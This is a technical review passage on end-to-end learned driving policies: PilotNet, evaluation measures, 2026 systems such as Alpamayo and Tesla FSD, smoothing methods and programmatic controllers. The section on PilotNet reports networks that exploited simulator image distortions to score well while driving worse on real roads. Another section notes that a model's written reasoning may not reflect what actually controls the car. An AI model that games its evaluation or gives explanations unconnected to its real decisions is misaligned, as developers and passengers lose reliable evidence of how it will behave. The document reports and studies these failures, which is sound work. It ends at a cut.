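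A demonstration at a Las Vegas trade show had already shown this kind of dependence. The team tuned the network on recordings from the course made during unusually rainy weather. When the sun came out, the car drove worse, and when workers changed the fences and banners around the course, it failed to stay in its lane. Retraining on new recordings fixed both problems for the show, but only on that course with those surroundings.

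### From a steering angle to a path

By 2020, PilotNet's main output was a path of 100 points, one metre apart, instead of a steering angle. A separate controller steered the car along this path. Bojarski and colleagues gave several reasons for the change. The same steering angle can produce different paths depending on the car, the road surface and the sideways slope of the road, so a network that ignores these may not keep the car centred. An angle also doesn't show the car's planned position a few seconds ahead, and it is hard to combine with the output of an obstacle-detection system.

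A path is easier to check than a steering angle, since another component can compare it with a map or an obstacle's position. But the car's behaviour then depends on both the network that produces the path and the controller that follows it. When the team made the controller follow the paths more closely, this exposed errors in the paths that the old controller had masked, and overall performance temporarily fell.

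The team's main measure was now the mean distance between failures, which is how far the car drives on average before a human has to take over. It rose from about 10 km in the early versions to about 500 km on highways for the best version in mid-2020. This fiftyfold improvement is only approximate. The later figure excludes places where highways split or merge. The published record of progress also comes from a simulator, where a failure meant that a wheel touched the lane boundary, while the 10 km figure describes driving on the Garden State Parkway.

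On a road trip from New Jersey to North Carolina and back, PilotNet needed one highway intervention in about 1,300 km, partly at night and in heavy rain. This gives some independent support for an average of 500 km between interventions, but a single event cannot determine the average precisely. If interventions occur at random, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 230 km to tens of thousands of km.

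### How the network exploited the simulator

In mid-2019, PilotNet's car began to get less stable on the road, even though the mean distance between failures kept rising in the team's simulator, the Augmented Resimulator. The team had added training data and adjusted both the network and the way they sampled the data.

The first clue came from recordings of lane changes that the team had accidentally included in the tests. Networks trained only to stay in their lane followed these lane changes perfectly. They could not have determined from the road ahead when the human driver had decided to change lanes, so they must have been getting this information from somewhere else.

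The source was the image distortion that DAVE-2's developers had considered harmless. The simulator shifts a real frame to show the view from the simulated car's position. Because the software assumes a flat world, a lamp post beside the road becomes slanted, and the slant increases with the simulated car's distance from the human driver's path. The slant therefore indicates how far the car is from that path and in which direction.

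The team had produced their shifted training images in the same way and labeled each with a path back to the human driver's. A network could therefore learn to steer to remove the distortions. This earns a high score in the simulator because it returns the car to the human's path, but camera images from a real road don't contain these distortions, so the network would lack the cue it had learned to use.

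Bojarski and colleagues saw the same behaviour even on artificial images of a perfectly flat world, which had no clues as obvious as a slanted lamp post. The networks were apparently using changes in pixels too subtle for people to see. By repeatedly choosing the designs with the best simulator scores, the engineers had also unintentionally selected for networks that exploited the simulator.

To measure the problem, the team drove the same route on the Garden State Parkway twice, once near the left edge of the lane and once near the right. They then let the network drive in simulations built from each recording. The network should take the same line in both simulations if it follows the road, but move left in the first and right in the second if it follows the distortions.

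The team scored the effect as

score = ½ |(y_L − ȳ)/h_L + (y_R − ȳ)/h_R| × 100%.

Here y_L and y_R are the network's average distances from the lane centre in the two simulations, ȳ is their average, and h_L and h_R are the human driver's distances. Distances are positive to the left and negative to the right. Suppose the human drove 0.6 metres left of centre and then 0.6 metres right, while the network drove 0.5 metres left and then 0.1 metres left. The network's two positions are 0.4 metres apart and the human's are 1.2 metres apart, so the score is 33%. Subtracting ȳ removes the network's constant tendency to drive left of centre, which is a fault but is unrelated to the distortions, so a network can score zero and still drive badly.

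Networks trained on human paths and tuned for the simulator often scored above 50%. The team brought the score below 5% by changing the training target from the human driver's path to the centre of the lane, which people had marked in the recordings. Human drivers typically wander about 20 centimetres to either side of the centre, so the distortions no longer indicated the exact target, but the lane did. The retrained networks also drove very well on the road. This result matters more than the score, because the distortions still indicate the rough target when the shift is large.

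The episode also casts some doubt on DAVE-2's simulated results, though not on its road results, because its simulator and its training data used the same image transformation. The left-and-right test was not available in 2016, so the size of any effect is unknown.

PilotNet's training data caused other problems as well, including wrongly labelled recordings that made the predicted path jitter from frame to frame.

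### Prediction error and driving success

Open-loop evaluation does not need altered images. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) measured how well open-loop evaluation predicts actual driving, using the 45 driving models mentioned earlier.

Codevilla and colleagues trained driving models in the CARLA simulator, varying the amount of data, the cameras, the depth of the network and the training method. Each model controlled only the steering, while an expert program controlled the throttle and brake. The models then attempted 25 trips in a town and weather that were absent from the training data. The researchers saved each model at several stages of training and compared its error on recorded driving with the share of trips it completed.

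| Recorded data | Measure of steering error | Strength of correlation with success |
|---|---|---|
| Forward camera | Mean squared error | 0.39 |
| Forward camera | Mean absolute error | 0.61 |
| Forward camera | Wrong choice of left, straight or right | 0.65 |
| Forward camera, with disturbed steering | Mean squared error | 0.54 |
| Three cameras | Mean squared error | 0.77 |

With ordinary recordings from one camera, the best measure reached only 0.65. Squared error did worst, even though DAVE-2 and many later networks minimised it in training. Changing the data helped more than changing the measure. The side cameras show views that the expert driver's forward camera never recorded, so they partly test whether a model can recover from its own errors.

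The study compared only the better half of the models on each measure. This tends to lower correlations because the remaining models are more alike, but it is still the relevant comparison for a developer choosing between reasonably good networks.

Average error on recorded driving can mislead about how well a model drives. Two of Codevilla and colleagues' models had similar errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one. The crashing model could drive straight for a while, then turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction.

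Squared error was an unreliable way to choose a network. In 12 comparisons between groups of models, the one with the lowest squared error drove best in only six. The one whose steering was least often wrong by more than a tenth of the correct angle drove best in ten. Codevilla and colleagues expected the correlation between steering error and driving quality to be generally weak on real roads too, though the exact figures might differ.

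### End-to-end driving in 2026

End-to-end networks are now far larger and receive much more information. The parameter counts for ALVINN below follow from the sizes of its layers.

| System | Input while driving | Parameters | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALVINN (1989) | Small camera and laser images | About 37,000 | Direction |
| ALVINN (later version) | Small camera image | About 5,000 | Direction |
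| DAVE | Two cameras | 72,000 | Turn left or right |
| DAVE-2 (2016) | One camera | 250,000 | 1/r |
| Alpamayo 2 Super (2026) | Up to seven cameras, recent motion, text | 34 billion | Path and written reasoning |

NVIDIA released Alpamayo 2 Super in August 2026 as an openly available model for developers. Its improvement over the earlier Alpamayo 1.5 Nano again differed between open-loop and closed-loop tests. In open-loop tests on 1,434 difficult recorded scenes, its predicted path was on average 0.911 metres from the real one, compared with 0.916 metres for the earlier model. In closed-loop simulations of 913 reconstructed scenes, it scored 1.50 and the earlier model 1.37, where higher is better. The closed-loop difference is proportionally much larger, but it is also uncertain because the scores' stated margins of error (0.13 and 0.10) overlap.

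The open-loop figure also makes the model look better than it is likely to be on the road, because it counts only the best of six predicted paths for each scene, while a car has to commit to one before the best one is known. Recorded scenes leave out other drivers' reactions. In NVIDIA's example, a neighbouring vehicle may continue on its recorded path even if the model's car changes lanes.

Developers increasingly train networks in closed loop as well as test them that way. NVIDIA (2026) announced AlpaGym, a system that trains driving models on the simulated consequences of their decisions. This addresses the lack of recovery examples that Pomerleau identified in 1989. However, the problem PilotNet had in 2019 could recur if developers train and score a policy on images with the same artificial features. A check like the left-and-right test would help, as would road tests that play no part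 in choosing the network.

As with the saliency maps, it is unclear whether the written reasoning reflects what controls the car. NVIDIA scores the reasoning by comparing it with reference labels on recorded scenes. A high score means the text resembles a good explanation, but the model could give a pedestrian as the reason for slowing down and still base its path on something else. A more direct test would be to remove the pedestrian from the images and check whether the path changes, similar to the 2017 test that moved the highlighted regions.

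*E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored report in 日経ビジネス電子版 Special on a Japanese industry conference, describes NVIDIA's plan to compress the 34-billion-parameter Alpamayo model to about 2 billion parameters for use in vehicles. A conventional driving system would run beside the compressed model, and another component would choose between their paths. Test results for the full model therefore do not automatically apply to the compressed one, let alone to the combined system. At the same conference, a PwC consultant described such combinations of hand-written rules and end-to-end networks as the mainstream approach. The Japanese company Turing, by contrast, presented a minivan in which a single model takes images from seven cameras and controls the vehicle.

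Commercial use has grown just as much. The driving-software company Momenta told the conference that it works with 26 carmakers. Tesla began sending version 15 of its Full Self-Driving software to a first group of customers in November 2026. The release notes, quoted in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026), describe an upgrade to every part of the end-to-end network.

Tesla claims that the new version needs 25 times fewer critical interventions. Nedelea notes in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company did not say what it was comparing against. Faisal cites an estimate by the news site Electrek of roughly 50,000 miles (80,000 km) between critical interventions, which would imply about 2,000 miles before the upgrade. The estimate is far above PilotNet's 500 km, but the two figures are not comparable without knowing which roads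 Tesla counted and what made an intervention critical.

Interventions are also becoming less useful as a measure, because some cars no longer have anyone who could intervene. In September 2026, Tesla put its Cybercab, a two-seat taxi without a steering wheel or pedals, into service in Austin, Texas, according to *让人类交出方向盘* from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体. By 22 September, Tesla had registered 476 robotaxis of all types in the state. A safety driver who takes over can usually end a car's mistake, and the intervention is logged, but a mistake in a Cybercab continues until the software corrects it, the car stops or there is a collision.

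## Why learned steering jitters and how it is steadied

Wrongly labelled recordings made PilotNet's path jitter, but steering can also be unsteady because of how training scores a policy, what information the policy receives and how it chooses between manoeuvres. To steady the steering, developers have filtered commands, penalised abrupt changes during training, redesigned networks and tied each plan to the one before. These remedies can delay the policy's response when the car must change course quickly.

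### Where the jitter comes from

Behavioural cloning scores each frame separately. Suppose the right steering angle stays at 1 degree for one second. A network that outputs 1.1 degrees in every frame has the same average error as one that alternates between 0.9 and 1.1 degrees, so training favours neither, although only the alternating output shakes the wheel.

Song and colleagues point out that a planner that uses only the current frame can also lose an important visual cue when something blocks the view, for instance when a lorry hides a lane marking. Coarse images cause similar trouble. Early PilotNet networks received about 3.9 pixels per degree, at which the full moon would be two pixels wide, and their paths sometimes swerved just before an off-ramp. Bojarski and colleagues increased the resolution of the distant road, which took 70% more computation. The car then drove 50% further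 between failures in their simulator, and on the road it stopped swerving where lanes split.

The wrong labels were harder to notice because the test car smoothed out much of the jitter and still drove reasonably well. To catch them, the team ran a trained network over newly labelled recordings, and experienced labellers rechecked any place where the network's path differed widely from the label. This check can miss errors common enough for the network to have learned them.

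Jitter also arises when there are two good ways to drive. A network with a single output may average them, which may be why Balesni and colleagues' regression network drifted towards side roads. A planner that scores several candidate paths avoids this averaging, but it can switch from one path to another. If a path 1.5 metres to the left of an obstacle scores 0.51 and one 1.5 metres to the right scores 0.49, a tiny change in the next image may reverse their ranking and move the planned path by 3 metres.

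Reinforcement learning has a different weakness, which *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated on a very simple task. A controller receives the gap between its position and a goal, and chooses how far to move. The ideal move equals the gap. Standard algorithms instead learned to make large moves in either direction, so the controller oscillated around the goal, even though the task had no noise or complicated physics.

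Developers often subtract a penalty for abrupt actions from the reward. This may not make the policy's actions smoother, because the algorithm improves the policy using its own estimate of future rewards, which can be inaccurate. Mysore and colleagues also found that networks were more prone to jitter when they issued commands much faster than the controlled system could respond.

### Filtering the commands

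The simplest remedy leaves the policy as it is and smooths its output. A low-pass filter moves only part of the way towards each new command:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + k(uₜ − yₜ₋₁)

Here uₜ is the network's command, yₜ is the command that reaches the steering motor, and k is a number between 0 and 1. At 30 commands a second, k = 0.1 gives a time constant τ of 0.3 seconds. After a sudden change in the network's command, the output covers about 63% of the change in 0.3 seconds and 95% in 0.9 seconds.

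The filter multiplies an oscillation that repeats f times a second by

1 / √[1 + (2πfτ)²].

The filter shrinks a steering flicker at five cycles a second to about a tenth of its size. But it leaves 95% of a weave that repeats every six seconds, which is close to the worst rhythm for motion sickness.

The filter delays steady changes in steering by about 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 25 metres per second travels 7.5 metres. On the bend with a 200-metre radius, at 20 metres per second, the delay leaves the car pointing 1.7 degrees too far outwards. It then drifts towards the edge of the lane at 0.6 metres per second until the policy corrects it. The filter delays the correction too, which can make the car weave.

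A filter may also disturb a policy that has learned without one. When Mysore and colleagues added three filters to a trained network in their simple task, two caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and the third caused a complete loss of control. They suggest that the network had adapted to the system's normal response and overcompensated when the filter changed it. Not every filter is dangerous, though. The steering mechanism in Balesni and colleagues' Lexus filtered out most of the jitter in some networks' commands, and the car still drove.

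Training the policy with the filter in place would let it adapt to the filter, but the policy would then need its recent history as an input, because the effect of a command depends on what is already in the filter. Mysore and colleagues had some success with this approach on simple tasks but could not make it work on a drone.

### Penalising abrupt actions during training

Mysore and colleagues instead changed what training optimises. Their method, Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), adds two penalties to the usual reinforcement learning objective J:

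J_CAPS = J − λ_T L_T − λ_S L_S

L_T = |π(sₜ) − π(sₜ₊₁)|

L_S = |π(sₜ) − π(s̄ₜ)|

The temporal term L_T penalizes differences between the policy's actions in two successive states, which encourages commands that change gently over time. The spatial term L_S penalizes differences between its action in the current state and its action in s̄ₜ, a copy of that state with a little random noise added. This encourages similar commands for similar states, near those that occur in training. The weights λ_T and λ_S set how much each term counts. Neither term guarantees a limit on how much the output can change.

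The main test used a quadrotor drone, whose controller had to match the rotation speeds the pilot requested. Mysore and colleagues trained the policies in simulation and then flew them. They compared these policies with a conventional controller and with the best policy from Neuroflight, an earlier project that had tried to make control smooth by carefully designing the rewards.

| Controller | Tracking error (°/s) | Current (A) | Roughness of motor commands |
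|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
| Temporal penalty only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Spatial penalty only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| Both penalties (CAPS) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

The roughness score gives more weight to faster oscillations. CAPS used 79% less current than Neuroflight, but its tracking error was 79% larger. Mysore and colleagues considered that error acceptable for flight. The conventional controller tracked the pilot's requests more closely than either. All ten policies they trained with CAPS could fly, but only a handful of Neuroflight's could. CAPS also used a simpler reward, so its penalties may not account for all of the differences.

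### From a drone to a car with a camera

Adding random noise to a drone's sensor readings imitates ordinary measurement error, but adding noise to individual pixels poorly imitates how camera images change. Cao, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Image-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Autonomous Miniature Racing Car*, therefore altered whole images by changing the brightness or contrast, adding blur or speckles, or rotating, shifting or rescaling them.

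ALVINN and DAVE-2 learned to recover from errors because their training paired shifted images with a different steering command from the original image. This penalty instead pushes the network towards the same command for both images, so the two methods are compatible only if the shift is small or the penalty is weak.

In simulation, a 1:18-scale car without the penalties completed 59 of 100 runs. With them it completed 87, and its average lap time fell from 18.1 to 13.3 seconds. Many of the remaining failures had a revealing cause: the penalties discouraged the car from braking and steering sharply enough in tight curves. Cao and colleagues then multiplied both penalties by

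√(speed × reward),

with speed and reward each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A car that is going fast but earning little reward, perhaps because it is about to leave the track, has a multiplier of about 0.3, so it can change its steering more freely. The car then completed 95 runs, and its steering was just as smooth.

On a real track, the version without penalties completed 7 of 15 attempts, the version with fixed penalties completed 9, and the version with adjustable penalties completed 11. Fifteen attempts each are too few to tell the versions apart with confidence, but they ranked in the same order in simulation.

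The difficulty in curves comes partly from the temporal penalty itself. Consider the steering sequences 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 2, 3. Every step changes the angle by 1 degree, so L_T is the same for both, although one shakes the wheel and the other turns steadily into a bend. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, penalised changes in the change instead:

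|(aₜ − aₜ₋₁) − (aₜ₊₁ − aₜ)|

This is 2 at each point of the zigzag and 0 throughout the steady turn. They also weighted the penalty more heavily when the action ends close to where it started, as it typically does in a zigzag.

In a test where a policy had to follow a smoothly rising and falling target, CAPS had the gentlest actions but followed the target worst, with an average score of −20.7. The unpenalised policy scored −16.6. Lee and colleagues' method scored −14.2, and its actions changed almost twice as much from step to step as those of CAPS because the moving target required larger changes.

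### What the 2026 studies changed

The spatial penalty seemed necessary because sensor noise can alter a state in any direction, while the temporal penalty covers only the changes that occur from one moment to the next. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the temporal penalty does more than this. Let T be the average squared difference between the actions in successive states. Let S be the average squared difference between the actions in two states that lead to the same next state. Then

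S ≤ 2T.

This is because the penalty pulls the actions in both earlier states towards the action in the next state they share. For a given next state, the average squared distance between the earlier actions and the action in that state is at least the variance of the earlier actions, which is half the average squared difference between pairs of them.

The result holds only on average, so the actions for a particular pair of states may still differ greatly. It also helps against sensor noise only if similar states often lead to the same next state. Two different camera images rarely lead to exactly the same next image, so the effect on a steering network could be much weaker than on the robots in the study.

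Ahn and colleagues used the temporal penalty alone and increased its weight gradually from zero, which let the policy learn the task before it had to act smoothly. Across five simulated tasks and two learning algorithms, the roughness score fell by 63% on average. With one algorithm, a simulated four-legged walker's task score was 3,656 without a penalty, 2,572 with the full penalty from the start and 4,251 with the gradual penalty. The walker moved less smoothly with the gradual penalty than with the constant one, but still about four times more smoothly than with no penalty.

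In another test, a real robot arm had to hold its hand within 10 centimetres of a target for one second. All three methods succeeded every time in simulation. On the real arm, the unpenalised policy succeeded for 8% of 36 targets, CAPS for 50% and the new method for 72%. Smoothness greatly improved the policy's success outside the simulator. The new method did not outperform CAPS at placing a cube, succeeding in five of ten attempts compared with six for CAPS.

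Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, kept a penalty on nearby states but found three reasons why an earlier version, L2C2, had little effect. One is how L2C2 weights the states it samples around the change from one state to the next. It gives closer states more weight, measuring distance by the coordinate that has moved furthest. With 100 coordinates, that coordinate has moved on average 99% of the permitted distance, so nearly every sample counts as distant and receives almost the lowest weight.

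L2C2 also measured the difference between actions on a scale capped at 1. When two actions differ greatly, the measure stays close to 1 even as they move closer, so training has almost no signal to correct the worst cases. L2C2 also averaged the penalty over all samples, so a few abrupt states could have little effect on it when most were smooth. Kobayashi and Yamanaka rescaled the weights, removed the upper limit and gave the largest differences priority.

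In ten trials, a real four-legged robot walked more smoothly and used less energy with the revised method, and it did not track the requested speed significantly worse. In a more extreme demonstration with sudden sideways commands, the robot stayed upright with the new penalty but fell without it. However, stronger smoothing worsened performance on a simulated task that rewarded speed.

The two studies disagree about whether a policy needs a separate penalty on nearby states, and neither tested a car. They agree that the way developers apply a penalty can matter as much as its formula. Kobayashi and Yamanaka's last correction also matters for safety, because a policy can have a low average penalty and still make the steering jump in a single frame.

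### Smoothing built into imitation

The CAPS penalties belong to reinforcement learning, but most steering networks learn by imitation. In *Smooth Imitation Learning for Online Sequence Prediction*, published in 2016, Le, Kang and colleagues built the smoothing into the policy itself:

aₜ = [f(xₜ, aₜ₋₁) + λh(aₜ₋₁)] / (1 + λ)

Here f is a learned function of the current input xₜ and the previous action, h is a simple prediction from past actions alone, and λ sets the balance between them. If h just repeats the previous action, λ = 9 gives the same result as the low-pass filter with k = 0.1.

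The algorithm differs in how it trains the policy. It runs the current policy so that the inputs include the policy's own previous actions rather than the expert's. It then constructs target actions that lead smoothly back to the expert's behaviour, fits a new policy to them, blends that with the old one and repeats. The learned part can therefore compensate for the delay that smoothing introduces.

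Le and colleagues applied the method to a camera that automatically follows a basketball game. Where the camera points doesn't affect the game, so they could replay one recording for every new version of the policy. A car's steering changes the next image it sees, so the same training would need a simulator or a car on the road.

### Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant

A limit on the policy's Lipschitz constant offers something stronger than a penalty on average changes. Al Makdah and colleagues combined such a limit with the error on the expert's recordings to bound the error elsewhere. Suppose the learned policy has Lipschitz constant L, the expert's policy has L*, and the learned policy is off by e on a recorded example. At an input a distance r from that example, the error is then at most

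e + (L + L*)r.

The bound holds because neither policy's output can change much over the distance r. It is useful when the recordings closely cover all relevant states, which is plausible for the low-dimensional state measurements that Al Makdah and colleagues assume. For camera images it quickly becomes too loose. If both constants are 0.2 degrees per unit of image distance, the bound allows an error of 1.2 degrees for an image 3 units from the nearest recorded one, which is more than the entire steering angle for the example bend.

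A single limit for all inputs also restricts the policy equally on an empty road and in an emergency. LipsNet, a design from 2023, lets the limit vary with the input. If g is an ordinary network with one input and slope g′, LipsNet's output is in essence

f(x) = K(x) g(x) / |g′(x)|,

where K(x) is a learned limit that training keeps small unless the task requires a larger one. Where K is constant and g is a straight line, the slope of f is exactly K.

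The division can make the output jump where the slope of g changes suddenly, as it does in a network of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose K is 1 and g equals 1 at a point where its slope rises from 1 to 4. The output then drops from 1 to 0.25. Limiting the slope almost everywhere therefore does not guarantee a Lipschitz constant for the whole function. LipsNet also has to calculate the slope for every command, and Kobayashi and Yamanaka consider this computation poorly suited to robots with small computers.

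Its successor, LipsNet++, penalises large slopes during training and filters the input by frequency. Ahn and colleagues compared it with their own method, giving both the same amount of tuning. On a simulated hopping robot with one learning algorithm, LipsNet++ halved the roughness score, but the average task score fell from 2,658 to 1,878. On other tasks it matched or exceeded the unpenalised policy's score, so the effect of limiting the slope on performance depends heavily on the task.

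### Neural circuit policies

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) based their network's design on biology in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*. Their controller has only 19 neurons, arranged in sparsely connected layers. Convolutional layers, which have far more units, first reduce the camera image to 32 features for the controller.

Each neuron has an internal state x that changes over time roughly as

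dx/dt = −r x + b,

where r and b depend on the neuron's inputs. If r were constant, this would be a low-pass filter with a time constant of 1/r. Because the inputs change r, the neuron can respond slowly on a straight road and quickly when the image requires it. In the original lane-keeping tests, the design withstood noise better than a purely convolutional network and two larger networks with conventional memory.

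The original comparison changed both the type of neuron and the wiring. *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses* (Farsang, Lechner and colleagues, 2024) separated the two in a closed-loop simulator built from recorded drives. Each network drove 125 times in summer and 125 times in winter, with and without random noise in the images. Leaving the road counted as a crash.

| Neurons and wiring | Crashes without noise (summer / winter) | With moderate noise | With strong noise |
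|---|---|---|---|
| 19 variable-speed, sparse | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1% |
| 19 variable-speed, fully connected | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 18% / 2% |
| 19 conventional, sparse | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 20% / 8% |
| 64 conventional, sparse | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 5% / 3% |
| 64 conventional, fully connected | 0% / 2% | 9% / 6% | 68% / 25% |

The sparse wiring helped networks of both kinds of neuron. With strong noise in summer, a sparsely wired network of 64 conventional neurons crashed less often than the original design, so the special neurons are not essential for robustness.

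Farsang and colleagues also report a "Lipschitz constant" for each network, but they divide the change in output by the time between frames rather than by the distance between images. Their figure therefore measures how fast the commands change and does not limit how strongly the network can respond to a new image. In summer without noise, the fully connected conventional network, which crashed most once noise was added, was at least as smooth as the others. It scored 0.0076, compared with 0.0081 for the original design, where lower is smoother.

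### Tying each plan to the last

Planners that choose among several paths need to stop switching between them without committing to a bad one. MomAD, Song and colleagues' method, starts with 18 candidates, six each for going left, right and straight on. It converts the previous plan and the candidates to the same coordinates and finds the candidate with the smallest Hausdorff distance from the previous plan. For two sets of points A and B, this distance is

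max{ maxₚ min_q |p − q|, max_q minₚ |p − q| },

where p is any point in A and q any point in B. In words, it finds the point on either path that is furthest from the other path and reports how far away it is.

The distance does not measure whether a change of plan is sensible. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second plans to continue straight for the next 30 metres. Half a second later, it can carry on, swerve 1.5 metres sideways or brake to a stop in 15 metres. The distances from the old plan are about 5, 5.2 and 10 metres, so this step favours the swerve over braking.

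After picking a path, MomAD combines the network's internal representation of that path with those of the previous candidates, generates a new set of paths and chooses the one with the highest score. This second stage can bring back a braking plan and carry over information about a vehicle that has just disappeared from view.

Song and colleagues compared MomAD with SparseDrive, the planner they built it on, in the 17 turning scenes. For plans six seconds ahead, MomAD reduced the average gap between successive plans from 2.90 to 1.93 metres and the collision rate from 2.57% to 2.31%. The drop in collision rate is 0.26 percentage points, or about a tenth of the original rate, not the 26% stated in the paper's abstract. On the full nuScenes validation set, the average collision rate for plans up to three seconds ahead was 0.09% with MomAD and 0.08% with SparseDrive.

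MomAD also improved closed-loop results on Bench2Drive. Adding it to SparseDrive raised the success rate from 16.71% to 18.11%, or about three more of the 220 routes, and the comfort score from 48.63 to 51.20. The larger gain that Song and colleagues highlight, 16.3%, is the relative increase from an older single-path planner's 15.00% to 17.44%. All these planners still failed on more than four in five routes.

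### When a policy copies its own past

A policy that receives its own past actions or plans may learn to repeat them, which researchers call the copycat problem. It is a case of causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the right action in the recordings but is not the reason for it. The DAVE team avoided this problem by giving their network only the current images.

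If a car is recorded at ten frames a second as it waits at a red light for 30 seconds and then pulls away, a policy that repeats the last command is wrong in only one of about 300 frames. When the same policy drives the car in closed loop, it never pulls away, because its last command was always to stand still. Using only the current images prevents this, but images from a single moment do not show how fast other vehicles are moving.

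In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla, Santana and colleagues trained policies in the CARLA simulator that received the car's current speed as well as its camera image. In the training data, a stationary car nearly always stayed still in the next frame. Some of the trained policies stopped for no reason, or stopped properly and then failed to restart, which the researchers called the inertia problem.

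De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine tested the cause more directly in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, also from 2019. They trained policies to copy expert players of video games and, in one version, displayed the expert's previous action on the screen. The policies shown this action predicted the recorded actions well but played worse than policies without it, a problem that a test on recorded data could not reveal.

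The proposed cures weaken the shortcut in different ways:

- Codevilla, Santana and colleagues trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image as well, which encouraged it to use visual signs that the car should be moving.
- Waymo's ChauffeurNet, a planner from 2018, removed the car's past motion from half of its training examples.
- De Haan and colleagues trained one policy that could work with many different subsets of its inputs. They then used a few trials, or questions to an expert, to find a subset that led to good behaviour.
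- In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, from 2020, Wen, Lin and colleagues trained a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal summary of the past. They trained the policy to prevent this while still predicting the next action.
- A later method by Wen and colleagues gives more weight to moments when the expert's action changes, such as the frame in which the waiting car pulls away.

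Each remedy has a drawback. Randomly removing past inputs also removes useful information about motion, and giving extra weight to changes can amplify the effect of wrong labels, which often look like sudden changes. Closed-loop training addresses the problem more directly, because a policy that never leaves the traffic light scores poorly, but the result depends on the simulator.

The objection applies to some methods in this section more than others. CAPS does not give the policy its past actions, although a strong temporal penalty can still discourage a necessary change of action. Neural circuit policies retain traces of earlier images, from which they could infer their past steering. Their low crash rates suggest that they did not mostly copy that steering in lane keeping, but those tests did not require the car to stop and restart.

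MomAD is the most at risk of copying because it deliberately uses the previous plan. A planner that only extended its last path would be almost perfectly consistent, so the smaller gaps between MomAD's plans don't rule out copying. The closed-loop gains are better evidence, but they amount to only a few routes. Song and colleagues also found that using two earlier frames instead of one made the plans slightly worse on turning scenes. A direct test would shift the previous plan a metre to one side, leave the current images unchanged and measure how far the new plan moves with it.

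## Driving policies written as readable programs

The smoothing methods above mostly make abrupt steering less likely but don't rule it out, and the policies they produce are still networks that nobody can read. Another approach is to replace the network with a short program. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (PIRL), Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) hoped that such a program would drive more smoothly and that ordinary software-checking tools could prove facts about it.

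### What the programs look like

PIRL's driving programs consist of PID controllers, a standard type of controller that engineers use for tasks such as cruise control. A PID controller compares a measurement with a target and calls the difference the error, e. It then computes

command = c₁ × e + c₂ × (sum of recent errors) + c₃ × (latest change in e).

The proportional term pushes the measurement towards the target. The integral term builds up if an error persists, for instance when a crosswind keeps pushing the car aside. The derivative term reacts to how fast the error is changing, so it reduces the correction when the car is already returning to the centre.

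Verma and colleagues tested the method in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. For a difficult track called Aalborg, it found this steering program:

steering = −0.97pₜ − 0.05(pₜ + pₜ₋₁ + pₜ₋₂ + pₜ₋₃ + pₜ₋₄) + 49.98(pₜ₋₁ − pₜ)

Here pₜ is the car's latest position across the track, with 0 at the centre and 1 or −1 at the edges. A steering command of 1 or −1 turns the wheels fully to one side. Suppose the last five positions were 0.106, 0.104, 0.102, 0.100 and 0.098. The first two terms add up to −0.12, which steers towards the centre. The derivative term adds 0.10 because the car is already heading there, so the command is only −0.02.

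The accelerator program has the same form but uses the engine speed r, on a scale from 0 to 1:

acceleration = 3.97(g − rₜ) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five values of g − r) + 48.79(rₜ₋₁ − rₜ)

The target g is 0.44 if the car's position is between −0.001 and 0.001, and 0.40 otherwise. On a track 10 metres wide, the car gets the higher target only when it is within 5 millimetres of the centre.

A reader can quickly see which inputs this program leaves out. The simulator supplied 29 sensor readings, but the accelerator program uses only engine speed and position. It uses no measurement of the road ahead, so the car cannot slow down before a bend. Finding an omission like this in a neural network would take many experiments.

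### How the search works

The researchers first train a network to drive by reinforcement learning. They also write a template, called a sketch, that allows PID controllers and "if" conditions for switching between them. The sketch leaves open which sensors to use, when to switch and what numerical values to use.

The algorithm records what the network does during a lap and generates a pool of programs that roughly imitate it. It drives a lap with each and keeps the one with the highest reward. Then it looks for a similar program that is closer to the network, as measured by

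Σ |program(h) − network(h)|,

where h runs over the recorded situations, each consisting of the recent sensor readings. It tries short programs first and tunes their numbers with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next values to try.

The new program soon reaches situations that the network never did, such as heading for a wall. So the algorithm lets the program drive a lap, records what the network would have done in each situation, and adds these pairs of situations and actions to the data. This addresses distribution shift in the same way as having an expert supply commands while a learner drives. The search repeats until the reward stops improving.

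Verma and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which were necessary. Without the added situations, or without the template, 12 hours of searching found no program that could finish a race on either track. Without a network to imitate, the search found a slow program for the easier track, CG-Speedway-1, and none for Aalborg. Removing the "if" conditions mattered much less, slowing laps by 0.04 seconds on CG-Speedway-1 and about 6 seconds on Aalborg.

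### Smoother steering and slower laps

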